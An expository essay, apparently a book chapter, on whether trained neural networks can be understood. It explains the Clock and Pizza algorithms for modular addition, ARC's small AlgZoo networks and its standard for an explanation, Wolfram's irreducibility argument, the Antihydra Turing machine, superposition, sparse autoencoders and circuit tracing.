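Modular addition means adding two numbers, dividing by a fixed number called the modulus and keeping the remainder. A clock uses a modulus of 12, so 10 o'clock plus 5 hours is 3 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small network does modular addition with a modulus of 113. This is the best-known case in which researchers have recovered a trained network's algorithm from its weights. It is also a good test of whether volume is the only obstacle to understanding, because a person could carry out this network's arithmetic.

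### The task and the weights

The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112, followed by an equals sign, and computes a score for each of the 113 possible answers. Its output is the answer with the highest score. Nanda and colleagues trained it on the sums of 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

The network is a transformer with a single layer. It looks up a list of 128 numbers for each token, combines the lists using four parallel attention operations, called heads, passes the result through 512 neurons and computes the scores. It has about 227,000 parameters and performs roughly half a million operations per sum. A person doing one operation every second, eight hours a day, would finish a sum in less than three weeks.

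Anyone can work out the same answer in seconds without the network, so the only unknown is how the network does it. After about 1,400 passes through the training pairs, it had only memorized their answers and did badly on all other pairs. It took roughly 10,000 passes to get nearly all the unseen sums right too. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. The network couldn't have memorized answers to sums it hadn't seen, so by then it must have had some way of adding.

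Reading the weights gives little idea of how the network does its arithmetic. Each of the 113 numbers, starting from 0, has its own list of weights. The first entries of these lists, taken in order, look like a jumble of positive and negative values. The sequence is a mixture of regular waves, and even a single wave is hard to recognise from its values. For example, a wave that rises and falls 35 times over the 113 numbers begins 1, −0.37, −0.73, 0.90, 0.07, −0.95.

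Tom Lieberum, a co-author of the paper, noticed that values inside the network repeat at regular intervals. A standard calculation called the Fourier transform can find how much of each wave a list of numbers contains. A list of 113 numbers can contain waves of 56 different frequencies. The network's lists contained only six of these in significant amounts, and its later parts made significant use of five, which rise and fall 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times across the list.

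### Adding by going round a circle

Waves are useful for modular addition because they describe movement around a circle. Suppose the numbers from 0 to 6 are equally spaced around a circle. Adding 6 means moving six steps forward, and the step after 6 leads back to 0. The cosine and sine of a number's angle are the coordinates of its position.

If the modulus is 7, a = 3 and b = 6, then the sum is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. Each step around the circle is a seventh of a full turn, an angle w of about 51.4 degrees. The algorithm has three steps.

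1. Look up the cosine and sine for each input. They are −0.90 and 0.43 for the number 3, and 0.62 and −0.78 for the number 6.

2. Combine them with two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) = (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb) = (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) = 0.97

3. Score every candidate answer c by its closeness to the resulting point:

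cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

The numbers −0.22 and 0.97 are the cosine and sine of the angle that represents 2. The calculation doesn't need to subtract 7, because nine steps and two steps around the circle end at the same point. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer.

The neighbours 1 and 3 don't score much lower, though, at 0.62 each. The remedy is to repeat the calculation at higher frequencies, where each step is two or three sevenths of a turn, and add up the scores.

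| Candidate c | One seventh | Two sevenths | Three sevenths | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Only the right answer scores high at every frequency. A modulus of 7 has just these three frequencies, and when all three are used, every wrong answer scores lower than the right one by the same large amount.

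Adding scores from several frequencies matters more in the real network. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The same answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores rules it out. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores 0.994 and 0.961 at these frequencies, but −0.65 at frequency 52. When the scores from all five frequencies are added, the right answer has a clearly higher total than the other 112.

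Step 2 multiplies a number that depends on a by a number that depends on b. A layer of neurons can't do this directly, because it multiplies activations only by fixed weights. Attention can, because it multiplies values by shares, and both can depend on the input. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four heads approximately compute such products, each for one frequency, while the other two seem to make the waves larger.

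### Evidence that the network does this

An algorithm that would give the right answers may not be the one the network uses, so Nanda and colleagues compared the algorithm with the network's outputs. Over all pairs of inputs, the network produces 113 × 113 × 113 scores, about 1.4 million. A sum of five cosines, with one adjustable coefficient for each frequency, accounted for 95 percent of the variation among these scores.

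The neurons fitted the account nearly as well. For 433 of the 512, a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variation in their activations. When the researchers replaced these neurons' activations with the formula's values, the network made no additional mistakes.

They also removed parts of the calculation, a method called ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network clearly worse, while removing any of the others did no harm. In a harsher test, they deleted the sines and cosines of all five frequencies from the neurons' output and kept everything else. The loss, a measure of error that is zero for perfect answers, rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the roughly 4.7 that guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give.

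When they did the reverse and kept only the five frequencies in the scores, the loss fell by 70 percent. This suggests that the rest was mostly noise, but it also means that the algorithm doesn't describe the network exactly. The remaining 5 percent of the variation and the other 79 neurons are also small gaps in the description.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting values, gave similar results. Each used a different set of three or four frequencies. Memorizing one network's weights would be useless for the next, but someone who knew the algorithm would only have to look up the new frequencies.

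Nanda and colleagues also measured how much of the network's performance at earlier stages of training came from the five frequencies. The circular method began to form after about 1,400 passes and grew steadily while the network was still failing tests on unseen sums. The sudden improvement on those tests came after about 9,400 passes, when training removed the memorized answers that were still interfering. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, grokking is still where researchers have demonstrated this kind of measurement most completely.

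So 227,000 unreadable numbers can implement a method that fits on half a page and that anyone who remembers some trigonometry can follow. This is encouraging for people who hope to understand larger networks, but it doesn't support the claim that the only obstacle is the amount of arithmetic. A computer can record every step for all 12,769 pairs in moments, but the researchers still needed the idea of looking for waves, and they report that even then the analysis took a great deal of manual work.

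### The Clock and the Pizza

A slightly different network can add in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention. In others, the researchers fixed attention to give every token equal weight, which prevents it from multiplying one input by the other. They called the algorithm described above the Clock and found that the networks with fixed attention used another, the Pizza.

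The Pizza algorithm also starts by placing the inputs on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8. Every other total has its own line. The algorithm can therefore add two numbers by finding which line their midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it falls into.

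This fails for numbers on opposite sides. On the clock, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but near-opposites cause similar trouble. The network compensates by using several circles, with different pairs opposite on each. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, it got 32.8 percent of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4 percent, and with six, all of them.

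The two algorithms leave different traces in the scores. In the Clock, the score for the right answer does not depend on how far apart the inputs are. In the Pizza, the score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

and the extra factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides. When the researchers isolated single circles in a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in its scores, against about 75 percent for the Clock formula. They also varied the strength of attention gradually. Networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as it increased, and wider networks switched later.

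Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 percent of those with one layer arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers did. Zhong and colleagues set a strict standard for a clean circle, so some of the others may have come close. But some placed the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left to future work. These networks did the same task as the ones people could explain and were no larger, so the difference was not in the amount of arithmetic.

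### What the neurons contribute

Nanda and colleagues described the waves that enter and leave the layer of neurons, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Zhong and colleagues checked that their neurons did the required job by trying every input, but did not explain how the neurons did it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained how the neurons do this in networks of the Pizza type.

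These neurons have to double the midpoint's angle. For example, the midpoint of 1 and 3 points towards 2, but the answer is 4, which is twice as far round the circle. Each neuron is most active when the midpoint lies in one direction and stays at zero when the midpoint lies in the opposite half of the circle. Its output weights then raise the score of the answer at twice the angle of that direction.

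One such neuron, or even a few, gives a crude result. Suppose there were only four, facing up, right, down and left. A midpoint halfway between up and right would activate two of them equally. Doubling turns the 90° between their directions into 180°, so they would push towards opposite answers and cancel out. With eight evenly spaced neurons, another one faces that midpoint directly, and the sum comes out right.

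Yip and colleagues recognised this as numerical integration, the method of estimating the area under a curve by cutting it into narrow strips and adding up the strips as if they were rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral with an exact value:

∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here φ is the angle that differs from neuron to neuron, and the integral runs once round the circle. The right-hand side is the score from step 3, apart from the constant ⅔. The equation shows why it is useful for each neuron's output angle to be almost exactly double its input angle, a pattern in the weights that would otherwise look like a coincidence.

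In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the neurons' sum differed from the true integral by 3 to 5 percent on average. They also wanted a guarantee that didn't require trying every input, like the compact proofs discussed earlier, but they could prove only that the error is at most 48 to 70 percent, depending on the frequency. They attribute the difference to their incomplete understanding of how the errors of neighbouring rectangles offset one another.

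They then trained the network again from other starting values, for 151 networks in all. In 100 of these, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output, as the explanation requires. In 78 of those 100, the doubling of the angle also held closely at every important frequency. So the explanation fits many of these networks but not all, even though they share the same design and task.

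The neurons in their main network carried out the Pizza algorithm, but the Clock formula fitted its final scores better, explaining 98 percent of the variation against 86 percent. Anyone judging from the scores alone would therefore have identified the wrong algorithm. Yip and colleagues traced the mismatch to weaker waves at twice the main frequencies. These waves raise the score of the right answer when the inputs are nearly opposite, which is where the Pizza algorithm is weak, so the final scores look like a Clock's.

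### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) question whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that all these networks use an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result about remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, so the number must be 10.

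A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 doesn't split into smaller factors. But according to McCracken and colleagues, each neuron still narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are far apart on another, so a few circles can single out the right answer. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so squaring the modulus doubles the number of frequencies. Counts from networks trained with many different moduli fitted this prediction well.

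For *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had published and examined the values that enter the neurons. For the frequency they examined, these values formed the same flat disc in both networks, as they would if each network had simply added the two positions. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

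If they are right, attention does not do the multiplying that the Clock account assigns to it, and the middle of the 2023 explanation needs revising. The circles at the beginning and the cosines at the end would remain. Part of the disagreement is about how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. "Narrow the answer down on several circles" describes both the Clock and the Pizza, just as "look the word up" describes both searching a dictionary from the front and opening it in the middle. But what attention passes to the neurons is a factual question, and researchers with access to every number in the network have answered it differently.

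He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, claim to fully explain a simpler kind of network, which has 512 neurons and no attention. In their example, with a modulus of 23, each neuron has a single frequency, and together the neurons cover all 11 possible frequencies. Any one neuron gives a noisy signal, but the neurons' angles are spread so evenly that the noise largely cancels. They also explain how a neuron gets its frequency. The random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, and the one that starts out strongest and best aligned grows much faster than the others. In much of their mathematics, they replace the max rule with squaring, which is easier to analyse.

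### Knowing what to look for

People who study these networks have the advantage of knowing exactly what the network is supposed to compute. They can also draw on existing mathematics, because mathematicians have long used waves to study remainders. For most of what a language model does, nobody has comparable mathematics to try.

This advantage extends to the theory of how such networks learn. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that earlier analyses assumed waves were relevant by breaking the weights down into waves from the start. Waves can represent modular addition, but this does not explain why training should find them. The paper tries to derive the waves from statistics of the training data. It also applies this approach to "exactly one of the two", the function of the nine-parameter network, to try to predict before training which structures the weights may form.

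Researchers have also looked beyond addition to other groups. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways to reorder five cards. Doing one reordering after another always has the same effect as a single reordering, but the order matters, unlike in addition. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the account of modular addition to a network that combines such reorderings. Each reordering has a matrix instead of a position on a circle, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined reordering. The theory of these matrices is well established, so here too the researchers knew what to look for.

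*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) began with a look at the weights and activations of networks trained on the same kind of task, and found something different. Almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, each shared by a family of related reorderings that mathematicians call a coset. All the reorderings that put the ace on top, for instance, form one coset. McCracken and colleagues regard this as a refutation of the matrix account. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) then proposed a further circuit and tested it with compact proofs. Knowing the right mathematics was not enough to establish which part of it the networks used.

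Theorists have since begun to study the question for every finite group at once, as in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026). But *Math for AI safety* (2026) distinguishes proving that an algorithm is correct, which mathematicians can do in advance, from finding that a trained network carries it out, which takes experiments. A network may use different matrices depending on its random starting values, and researchers still learn which ones it uses only after training.

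Such networks may also lack notions that a mathematician would consider basic. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) searched small networks trained on group operations for some of these notions. They found hints that the networks capture the fact that a + b equals b + a, and the researchers could reliably tell from the internal values whether an element belonged to certain subgroups. They could not extract the identity element, which leaves every element unchanged and is 0 in modular addition.

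## Small networks that nobody has fully explained

ARC put substantial effort into understanding a trained network with only 432 parameters and did not fully succeed, which suggests that volume is not the only obstacle. The network belongs to *AlgZoo*, a collection ARC released in January 2026 of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32. The network that adds modulo 113 has about 227,000 parameters, but researchers were able to explain it, partly because they could draw on existing mathematics.

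### Finding the second-largest number

The networks in AlgZoo fall into four families, each trained on a different simple task. ARC has spent by far the most time on the family trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 3, 9, 5, the right answer is "third".

These are recurrent networks, which read a list one number at a time and update the same few neurons after each number. Every update uses the same weights:

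new activations = max(0, A · old activations + B · next number)

A and B are tables of weights. A third table turns the final activations into one score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer.

The smallest network ARC describes has two neurons and ten parameters. It reads only two numbers, x1 and x2, so the second-largest is simply the smaller one. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. ARC also wrote a version by hand that never makes a mistake. After both numbers, its neurons hold

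h1 = max(0, x2 − x1)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

The score for the first position is h1 − h2, and the score for the second is h2 − h1. For the list 3, 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, so the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position.

The trained network's weights have the same pattern of plus and minus signs but different sizes. ARC's explanation starts from the fact that each neuron either passes its total on or outputs zero. This divides the possible inputs into six regions, and within each region the difference between the two scores is a·x1 − b·x2 for some positive numbers a and b. In four of the regions, knowing which of a and b is larger is enough to show that the answers are right. In the other two, a and b would have to be equal for perfect accuracy, but they differ by about one part in 2,000. The network therefore fails only when x1 and x2 are extremely close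 together. ARC calculated that this happens about one time in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

### ARC's standard for an explanation

For ARC, explaining a trained network means estimating its loss mechanistically, from the network's weights and structure rather than by generalising from sample runs. In these examples ARC estimates accuracy, which is closely related to loss. A mechanistic estimate can be very poor. For example, someone who knows only that a network chooses among ten positions could guess that it is right 10 percent of the time.

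ARC has two ways of judging how good an estimate is. One is to compare it with random sampling, which means running the network on many random lists and counting the right answers. If a network is right 95.3 percent of the time, a sample of 1,000 lists will typically miss that figure by about 0.7 percentage points, and a sample of 100,000 by about 0.07. A mechanistic estimate has to come at least as close with the same amount of computing. *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains why ARC adopted this goal, which is more concrete than its earlier ones and more directly tied to useful applications.

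The other way is surprise accounting, which ARC measures in bits. One bit is the surprise of learning how a fair coin landed. For the ten-parameter network, ARC counted 14 bits for checking the signs of all ten parameters and the sizes of four of them. Comparing a with b in four regions added 4 bits, and finding them almost equal in the other two added about 22, for a total of 40. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. It thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, because training probably had to make a and b nearly equal.

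ARC concedes that checking the regions one by one is "brute force" and would not accept the same analysis of a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The 32-parameter network, which has four neurons and takes three numbers as input, is already deep enough to need a better method. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights so that one check could cover several cases. The resulting estimate of the network's 98.5 percent accuracy was roughly as efficient as sampling, but ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network. It again used the analysis to write an improved version by hand, this one 99.99 percent accurate.

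### The network with 432 parameters

The next network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. One run takes fewer than 6,000 multiplications and additions, so a person doing one operation per second would finish in under two hours.

ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. Suppose the network has just read 3, 9, 5:

- Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, which is 9.
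- Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised the maximum, which is 0.
- Neuron 7 holds the gap between the maximum and the latest number, which is 4.
- Neuron 6 holds the same gap with the second-to-last number left out. Without the 9, the maximum is 5, so the gap is 0.

Neuron 1 works like neuron 6 but leaves out the number before the one neuron 6 leaves out. Leaving numbers out suits this task because removing a number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to write by hand a 22-neuron network that leaves out each of the ten numbers in turn and is 99 percent accurate.

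But the trained network has only 16 neurons, and ARC could not match most of them to neurons in the handwritten one. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, which makes them hard to study separately. The descriptions of the first five are also approximate, and ARC had no way to account for the errors. It therefore had no adequate estimate of the network's accuracy.

ARC published the network with a challenge to find a method that estimates its accuracy from the weights as efficiently as sampling does. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC suggests testing the method on many copies of the network with noise added to their weights. For most of the larger networks in AlgZoo, ARC would consider success "a major research breakthrough".

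One of the readers who tried to explain the network studied four neurons and found that three quantities almost determine their total inputs: the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. A formula using these quantities explained 99.2 percent of the variation in those inputs. The reader had not examined most of the other neurons, did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number, and called the result far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards.

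Another reader, Keane, found that the activations move along a spiral as the network reads the list, so the angle records the position of a number. A smaller correction separates lists in which the largest number comes first from those in which the second-largest does. A commenter replied by asking for an estimate of the network's accuracy based on patterns deduced from the weights instead of observed in runs. Keane made progress by working out which neurons are active at each step, which reduces the rest of the calculation to weighted sums. Neither reader reported an estimate that could compete with sampling, so neither met ARC's standard.

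A defender of the volume claim could reply that even a network with only 432 parameters covers many cases. Each of the 16 neurons is either at zero or above it after each of the ten numbers. That allows up to 2^160 combinations, or about 10^48, although the network cannot reach most of them. The reply is fair, but it changes the claim from too many steps to too many cases. In the 32-parameter network, ARC used symmetries to cover many cases at once. Nobody has found enough patterns of this kind in the larger network, and repeating the arithmetic would not reveal them.

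### Wolfram's minimal models

The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram thinks that most trained systems have no complete pattern to find. His argument relies on computational irreducibility, which, according to *A Dissection of NKS* (2013), means that no way of predicting a process is substantially faster than running it.

Wolfram's usual examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule produces each new row from the one before. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. If the first row has a single black cell, then after 2, 4, 8 or any other power of two steps, the only black cells are the two that many places to the left and right of the start. This makes the process reducible, since anyone can describe the row after 1,024 steps without working out the rows in between. Rule 30 is about as short,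 but nobody has found a comparable shortcut for it or proved that none exists.

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram looked for this kind of behaviour in systems much simpler than ordinary neural networks. In one of them, each place in a grid uses one of two rules, and the choice of rule acts as a weight. Wolfram wanted a grid in which the pattern from a single black cell survives for exactly 50 steps. His program changed one randomly chosen place at a time and kept the change unless it made the result worse.

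This simple procedure easily found grids that worked. Different runs found different ones, and most looked to Wolfram as if they just "happen to work". He also evolved a grid that, after 50,000 changes, came close to computing a simple mathematical function, and he saw no identifiable mechanism in that one either. He concludes that machine learning picks out complicated computations that happen to give the right results, and that people may find pockets of order in such a system but no "general narrative explanation" of what it does.

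The 50-step task has a solution that is easy to explain. Under the first of Wolfram's two rules, a lone black cell stays black forever, and under the second it turns white. The pattern ends on time if every position uses the first rule except the one in the cell's column at step 50, which uses the second. Wolfram notes that such a solution is easy to construct but that the random search normally doesn't find it.

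His conclusion goes further than this evidence. He judged the grids largely by looking at pictures of them, and the weights of the modular-addition network also look like a jumble until someone searches them for waves. A complicated picture also doesn't prove that a process is irreducible. The 50-step task is unusual too, because the grid has to work for only one starting pattern, so nothing in the search favors a method that would work more generally. A network that must answer questions outside its training data is under more pressure to find regularities.

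### A machine whose rules fit on one line

Outside neural networks, there is a clearer case of short rules with behaviour that nobody can predict. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The one known as Antihydra has six internal states and two symbols, and bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, a page by an online research collaboration, gives all its rules in one line:

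`1RB1RA_0LC1LE_1LD1LC_1LA0LB_1LF1RE_---0RA`

The first three characters mean that if the machine is in state A and reads a 0, it writes a 1, moves right and goes into state B. The next three are the instruction for reading a 1 in state A, and the other five groups cover states B to F. The dashes mean that the machine halts if it reads a 0 in state F.

Nobody knows whether this ever happens when the tape starts with only 0s. The question came up in the search for the sixth Busy Beaver number, which is the largest number of steps that a six-state machine of this kind can take before halting (Aaronson, *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*). The fifth is 47,176,870. To find the sixth, mathematicians have to settle whether Antihydra halts. In *Antihydra*, mxdys and racheline (2024) identified it as the first six-state machine to raise a problem this difficult. The problem was still unsolved at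 the end of October 2026.

People understand what Antihydra computes. It is equivalent to a procedure that starts with the number 8 and a counter at 0. Each step adds 2 to the counter if the number is even or subtracts 1 if it is odd, then multiplies the number by 1.5 and rounds down. The numbers begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. The machine halts if the counter ever reaches −1.

If odd and even numbers came up like coin tosses, the counter would rise by an average of 0.5 per step and would almost certainly never fall to −1. bbchallenge lists Antihydra as "probviously non-halting" for this kind of reason. But the sequence is deterministic, and nobody has proved that Antihydra never halts.

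So someone can know a system's every rule, and even its algorithm, and still be unable to answer a simple question about it. If Antihydra never halts, a reader with unlimited time could not discover that just by following its steps. A network's forward pass always ends, so the same reader could work out the output for any given input. Antihydra shows that short rules can be hard to understand, but not that trained networks are hard in the same way.

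### What training adds

ARC's handwritten networks and Wolfram's easy solution show that these tasks have tidy solutions. Training and random search produced less tidy networks and grids, which suggests that part of the difficulty comes from how people obtain a network rather than from its size.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* by Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) makes the most direct comparison. It uses small networks that each draw one picture by turning the coordinates of a point into a colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose pictures they liked and the site generated variations on them. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train other networks with the same layout to draw the same pictures.

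The two networks drew almost identical pictures but were very different inside. In the Picbreeder network that draws a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, changing a weight tended to distort the picture in ways that had little to do with its parts. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one thing, such as the symmetry of the face, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because the pieces for different things interfere with one another.

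Size can't explain this difference, since the two networks have the same layout. But the experiment doesn't show that gradient descent always produces disorder, because a network that draws one picture has nothing to generalise to, and Picbreeder's visitors had no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues only hypothesise that large models have the same problem. Gradient descent did find orderly waves for modular addition, although Zhong and colleagues found that even on that task a single network can run several algorithms in parallel.

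ARC's work on random networks also suggests that training matters more than size. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method for estimating a network's average output from its weights without running it. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and random weights, the method beat sampling, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the operations. Such a network has more than 300,000 weights, but ARC could not do as well with the trained network of 432 weights. The method's advantage over sampling grows with the width of the layers, although it works less well as depth increases.

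The method works because the activations in a wide random network nearly follow a bell curve, so it only has to track small departures from that curve. Training can make specific, more complicated departures important, and ARC does not yet have a good way to find them. The comparison is not quite fair, since a random network performs no task and estimating its average output is a modest goal. Still, that estimate was easier to make for a network of hundreds of thousands of random numbers than for one of a few hundred trained numbers. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the page for a $100,000 contest on the same problem, calls trained networks "remarkably hard", and the contest uses only random ones.

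### Too little effort or too strict a standard

Perhaps the 432-parameter network remains unexplained because few people have tried. ARC thinks researchers have put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex networks and too much, by comparison, into partly understanding enormous ones. Some readers took up its challenge out of interest and made real progress. Other efforts include Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series about small networks that find a maximum or count distinct symbols. But these efforts are very small compared with the work on language models.

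ARC's standard is also demanding. Most people would say they understood a method if they could describe it and explain why it works, even if they couldn't calculate how often it fails. An earlier contest shows that whether a network counts as understood can depend heavily on the standard. Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes a puzzle in which contestants had to find the rule behind a small transformer's training labels. The winners explained how the network worked but did not find the rule. According to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, they argued that finding it would not be tractable, and Casper marked the puzzle "solved" with an asterisk.

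ARC's standard can also be too easy, because a computer may produce an estimate that meets it without anyone learning how the network works. ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not "interpretability". Failing to meet the standard is therefore weak evidence that people cannot understand a network.

People already understand part of the 432-parameter network by a looser standard, and with a few months of work they might understand the rest. That would show that the network is intelligible, but not that the amount of arithmetic is the only obstacle. Anyone can work through a run in an afternoon, so the months would go into finding out what the other neurons do.

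## What size adds to the difficulty in language models

Olah's condition for understanding a network is that people can split it into parts that each have their own meaning. This is hard to do with a large language model because it has so many parts. The parts are also hard to find because the model doesn't store each piece of information in its own place, a problem that can arise with only two neurons.

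### Three features in two neurons

Suppose part of a network has to keep track of three features of a text: whether it is in French, whether it is about food and whether it contains computer code. Only two neurons are available, and in this example they don't apply the max rule, so their activations can be negative. The network could give one neuron to French and the other to food, and ignore code. It could also give each feature its own pair of activations:

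| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Food | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Code | −0.5 | −0.87 |

On a graph, these pairs are three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. To read off a feature, a later part of the network multiplies the two activations by that feature's pair of numbers, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. For a French text about neither food nor code, the activations are 1 and 0. The total for French is 1·1 + 0·0 = 1. The totals for food and code are both −0.5, so each becomes 0. All three results are correct, and the method works equally well for a text that has only one of the other features.

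A French recipe has two of the features, so their pairs add up to 0.5 and 0.87. The totals are 0.5 for French, 0.5 for food and 0 for code, so the right features show up, but at half strength. If a text has all three features, the pairs cancel out, and the network can't distinguish it from a text with none. This sharing of neurons, called superposition, therefore works only if the features seldom occur together.

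Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022). When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four, and at 90 percent it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Larger networks have much more room to store more features than they have dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

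Superposition makes single neurons misleading. In the table, the first neuron has the value −0.5 both for recipes and for computer programs. Someone who studied only this neuron might look for a connection between the two that doesn't exist. Switching the neuron off wouldn't help, since it would erase French and also weaken food and code from 1 to 0.75. Neurons in real models can be just as confusing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that may respond to city names, date formats, pieces of programming languages and personal names, depending on the context.

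*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a neuron that responds to unrelated things does not prove that a model uses superposition. Elhage and colleagues also say it is very unclear how much of what they saw in tiny networks applies to real ones.

If superposition is common in language models, though, more arithmetic could make them easier to understand, contrary to what the volume claim implies. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network with superposition behaves like a noisy copy of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. The larger network would take longer to run, but a person could study its neurons one by one.

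### From activations to features

Nobody has the imaginary larger network, so researchers try to recover its features from the activations of the network they have. One tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that works in three steps:

1. It multiplies a list of the model's activations by a table of weights to get one number for each possible feature. There are far more possible features than activations.
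2. It sets most of these numbers to zero and keeps the few that are large enough.
3. It multiplies the remaining numbers by a second table to rebuild the original activations.

Training adjusts the two tables so that the rebuilt activations are close to the originals and few features are active at once. For the two neurons above, a good autoencoder would turn the activations 1 and 0 into 1 for French and 0 for food and code, then turn these three numbers back into 1 and 0. The features come without labels, so people work out what each one means afterwards, often by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

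A sparse autoencoder identifies only some of what a model's activations represent. It may show that the model represents the text as French, but not how the model reached that result or what it does with that information. A transcoder comes closer to explaining the calculation. It learns to predict the output of a layer of neurons from the layer's input, so its features can replace the layer's own arithmetic.

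In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the neurons of a small 18-layer language model with the ten million features of a cross-layer transcoder and left attention unchanged. Each feature reads activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The modified model chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of the test prompts. The test left out easy prompts, those the original model got right with at least 80 percent confidence.

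The features still have to be connected, which Ameisen and colleagues do with an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features affected one another on a single prompt. They run the model and note which features are active. Where the transcoder's output differs from the real neurons' output, they add an "error node" that makes up the difference. They also fix the share of attention given to each token at its value from that run. Each feature's total is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1.

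A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so a program removes everything that hardly affects the output. People then group features that play similar roles. Because the graph describes the transcoder, they also have to test its predictions by changing features in the original model.

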